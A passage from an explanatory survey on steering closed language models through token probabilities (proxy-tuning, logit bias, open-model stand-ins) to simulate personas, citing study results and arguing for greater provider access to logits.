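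The method did worse with a specialised small model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Python solved 53.6% of one set of programming problems by itself, while the 13-billion and 70-billion models solved 42.8% and 50.6% when proxy-tuned with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pre-training adds little once a model has specialised. A persona model trained on one character's writing might have the same problem.

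The analysis of individual tokens under proxy-tuning is more encouraging for personas. The words whose probability rose most were largely stylistic, in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning changed token probabilities more than twice as much on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, as on the right.

Ordinary proxy-tuning requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models could then steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

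#### Four letters from GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on a closed model, GPT-3.5. The interface returned only five logprobs per position and couldn't continue a partial reply, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted only the scores for the letters A to D. For the small tuned model, they trained Llama 2 7B on up to ten articles retrieved for each test question.

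The stronger model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small model scored 28.4% before training and 37.2% after it, so the difference between two weak models can improve a much stronger one. But few users could find training text so closely matched to their questions, and this result does not show that the method can sustain a persona over a paragraph. OpenAI's interface still has no documented way to continue a partial reply.

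### Training the correction with the large model

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model by itself and combines it with the large one afterwards. Consistent proxy tuning instead trains the small model so that the combined score gives the right answer, which requires the large model's logits for every training example. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) queried the large model on only about 1.5% of the examples and trained a statistical model to estimate the large model's logits on most of the rest.

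They compared the methods on 11 tasks with a few possible answers each, such as classifying news articles. The average accuracies were:

| Large model | Alone | Proxy-tuned | With estimated logits in training | Small model alone, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 90.8 |
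| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

The "small" Mistral model is an earlier version of the same size as the large one. Ordinary proxy-tuning slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy, and in every row the small model alone did better than ordinary proxy-tuning. Training the correction with estimated logits beat the small model alone in three of the four rows, but by less than two percentage points. Anyone considering a proxy for a persona should therefore test the small persona model alone first.

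Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, also train a small model together with a large one, but multiply their probabilities:

p(i) ∝ p_large(i) × r(i)

Training adjusts only the small model's probabilities, r, until the product fits a set of example texts. If the large model gives " really" a probability of 0.002 at some point and the persona's texts use it there 20% of the time, training should raise r for " really" until the product is close to 0.20. A contrast with a hand-picked β might overshoot, so this method is better for estimating how often a persona uses a word, provided there are enough examples of the persona's writing.

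Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on open models treated as closed. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.064 to 0.267 on a task that involved writing sentences from given words, while a new small model trained on the same examples scored 0.075.

The test closest to a persona was imitating the style of Adidas product descriptions. Llama's score rose from 0.012 to 0.061, compared with 0.018 when the prompt contained three examples. But the small model alone scored 0.051, and scores varied enough between runs that this difference could be due to chance. The large model may therefore have contributed little to the brand's voice.

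#### One fixed adjustment

A simpler correction uses the token bias that some interfaces offer. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit at every position. The method has four steps:

1. Sample many answers and give each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
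2. Pick random positions in each answer, and divide the reward by the probability the model gave the token there.
3. Average these values for each token, counting zero wherever a different token appeared. The result estimates the average reward if someone inserted that token at a random position and the model continued from there.
4. Add a small constant to each estimate, take the logarithm, and subtract the average over all tokens. This gives the biases.

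Dividing by the probability keeps common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. Learning the biases requires the probability of each sampled token, but not the full distribution.

On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. With a reward for brevity, its average answer shrank from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. For a persona, a judge model could reward answers that stay in character, though Cohen and colleagues did not test this. Such a bias, like steering at the last layer, would favour "really" just as strongly where no child would use it.

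### An open model as a stand-in

Researchers can also leave the closed model out and study the persona entirely in an open model, where they can use every method that requires logits or weights. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) reads a model's probability for every point on a rating scale instead of asking it for an answer. Measuring a persona's view of a survey statement this way would take one run instead of hundreds of samples. Katz warns that a model can split its probability among several spellings of the same answer, so the prompt should specify the answer format.

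At least one finding from open models has been transferred to closed ones with some success. Liu, Xu and Li (2025), in *Token Signature*, used the token probabilities of several small open models to decide which questions call for step-by-step reasoning, then applied those decisions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This reduced the number of tokens by 35.8% while accuracy remained high. The decisions may have transferred because they depend largely on the question. A persona's exact probabilities may transfer less well because they depend much more on the model.

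In Dong and colleagues' tests without a contrast, Qwen-2.5-14B and Olmo-32B scored about equally well in mathematics when prompted to act as strong students, but the weak-student prompt barely affected Qwen's score and sharply lowered Olmo's. Qwen's weak-student result therefore didn't predict Olmo's. *The Assistant Axis* found a similar main direction of variation among characters in three open models, but a shared direction doesn't imply that the models' probabilities are equal.

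Researchers can check whether an open model is a good stand-in for a closed one by comparing them on questions with few possible answers. Suppose the open model's persona answers "yes" with probability 0.80, and the closed model's persona answers "yes" in 55 of 100 samples. If the two personas had the same probability, a gap this large would occur by chance in far fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments, so the open model is a poor stand-in on that question. Agreement on many varied questions would justify more trust in the stand-in, but not in its probabilities for words too rare to appear in 100 samples.

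Fine-tuning the open model on the closed model's answers might bring the two closer, but that is distillation, which providers try to prevent. It is safer to use the open model to design the experiment. Researchers can find which persona prompts and questions produce the largest differences in the open model, then sample the closed model to check whether those differences appear there too.

### Asking for more access

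Several researchers who developed these methods want providers to release more of their models' output. Liu and colleagues ask providers to share at least the output probabilities, so that customers can adapt a model while its weights stay private. Hiranandani and colleagues want providers of closed models to publish logits alongside text. They argue that prompts often can't capture a brand's tone, and that some companies don't want to send private data to a provider for fine-tuning.

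*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems that they could find with access to its weights, activations and gradients. The paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks.

Providers have good reasons to refuse general access to logprobs, since they make distillation easier and contrastive decoding can amplify harmful behaviour. These objections are weaker when access is limited to a few vetted researchers under contract, or to a small number of distributions.

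An agreement to provide "grey-box access" may not be enough for a persona contrast, because the evaluator might still see only a few likely tokens. The agreement would have to let the evaluator set both system prompts, continue a partial reply, and get scores under both prompts for every token that passes the plausibility cutoff.

A provider could avoid releasing logits by running the contrast itself. The researcher would submit two prompts and a value of β and receive only sampled text. The provider could limit β and screen the output for harmful content. Distillers could still train on the text, but they would not receive the probabilities of unsampled words. Researchers who need importance weights could ask for one number per answer, the product of its divisors, which would reveal far less than a full distribution at every token.
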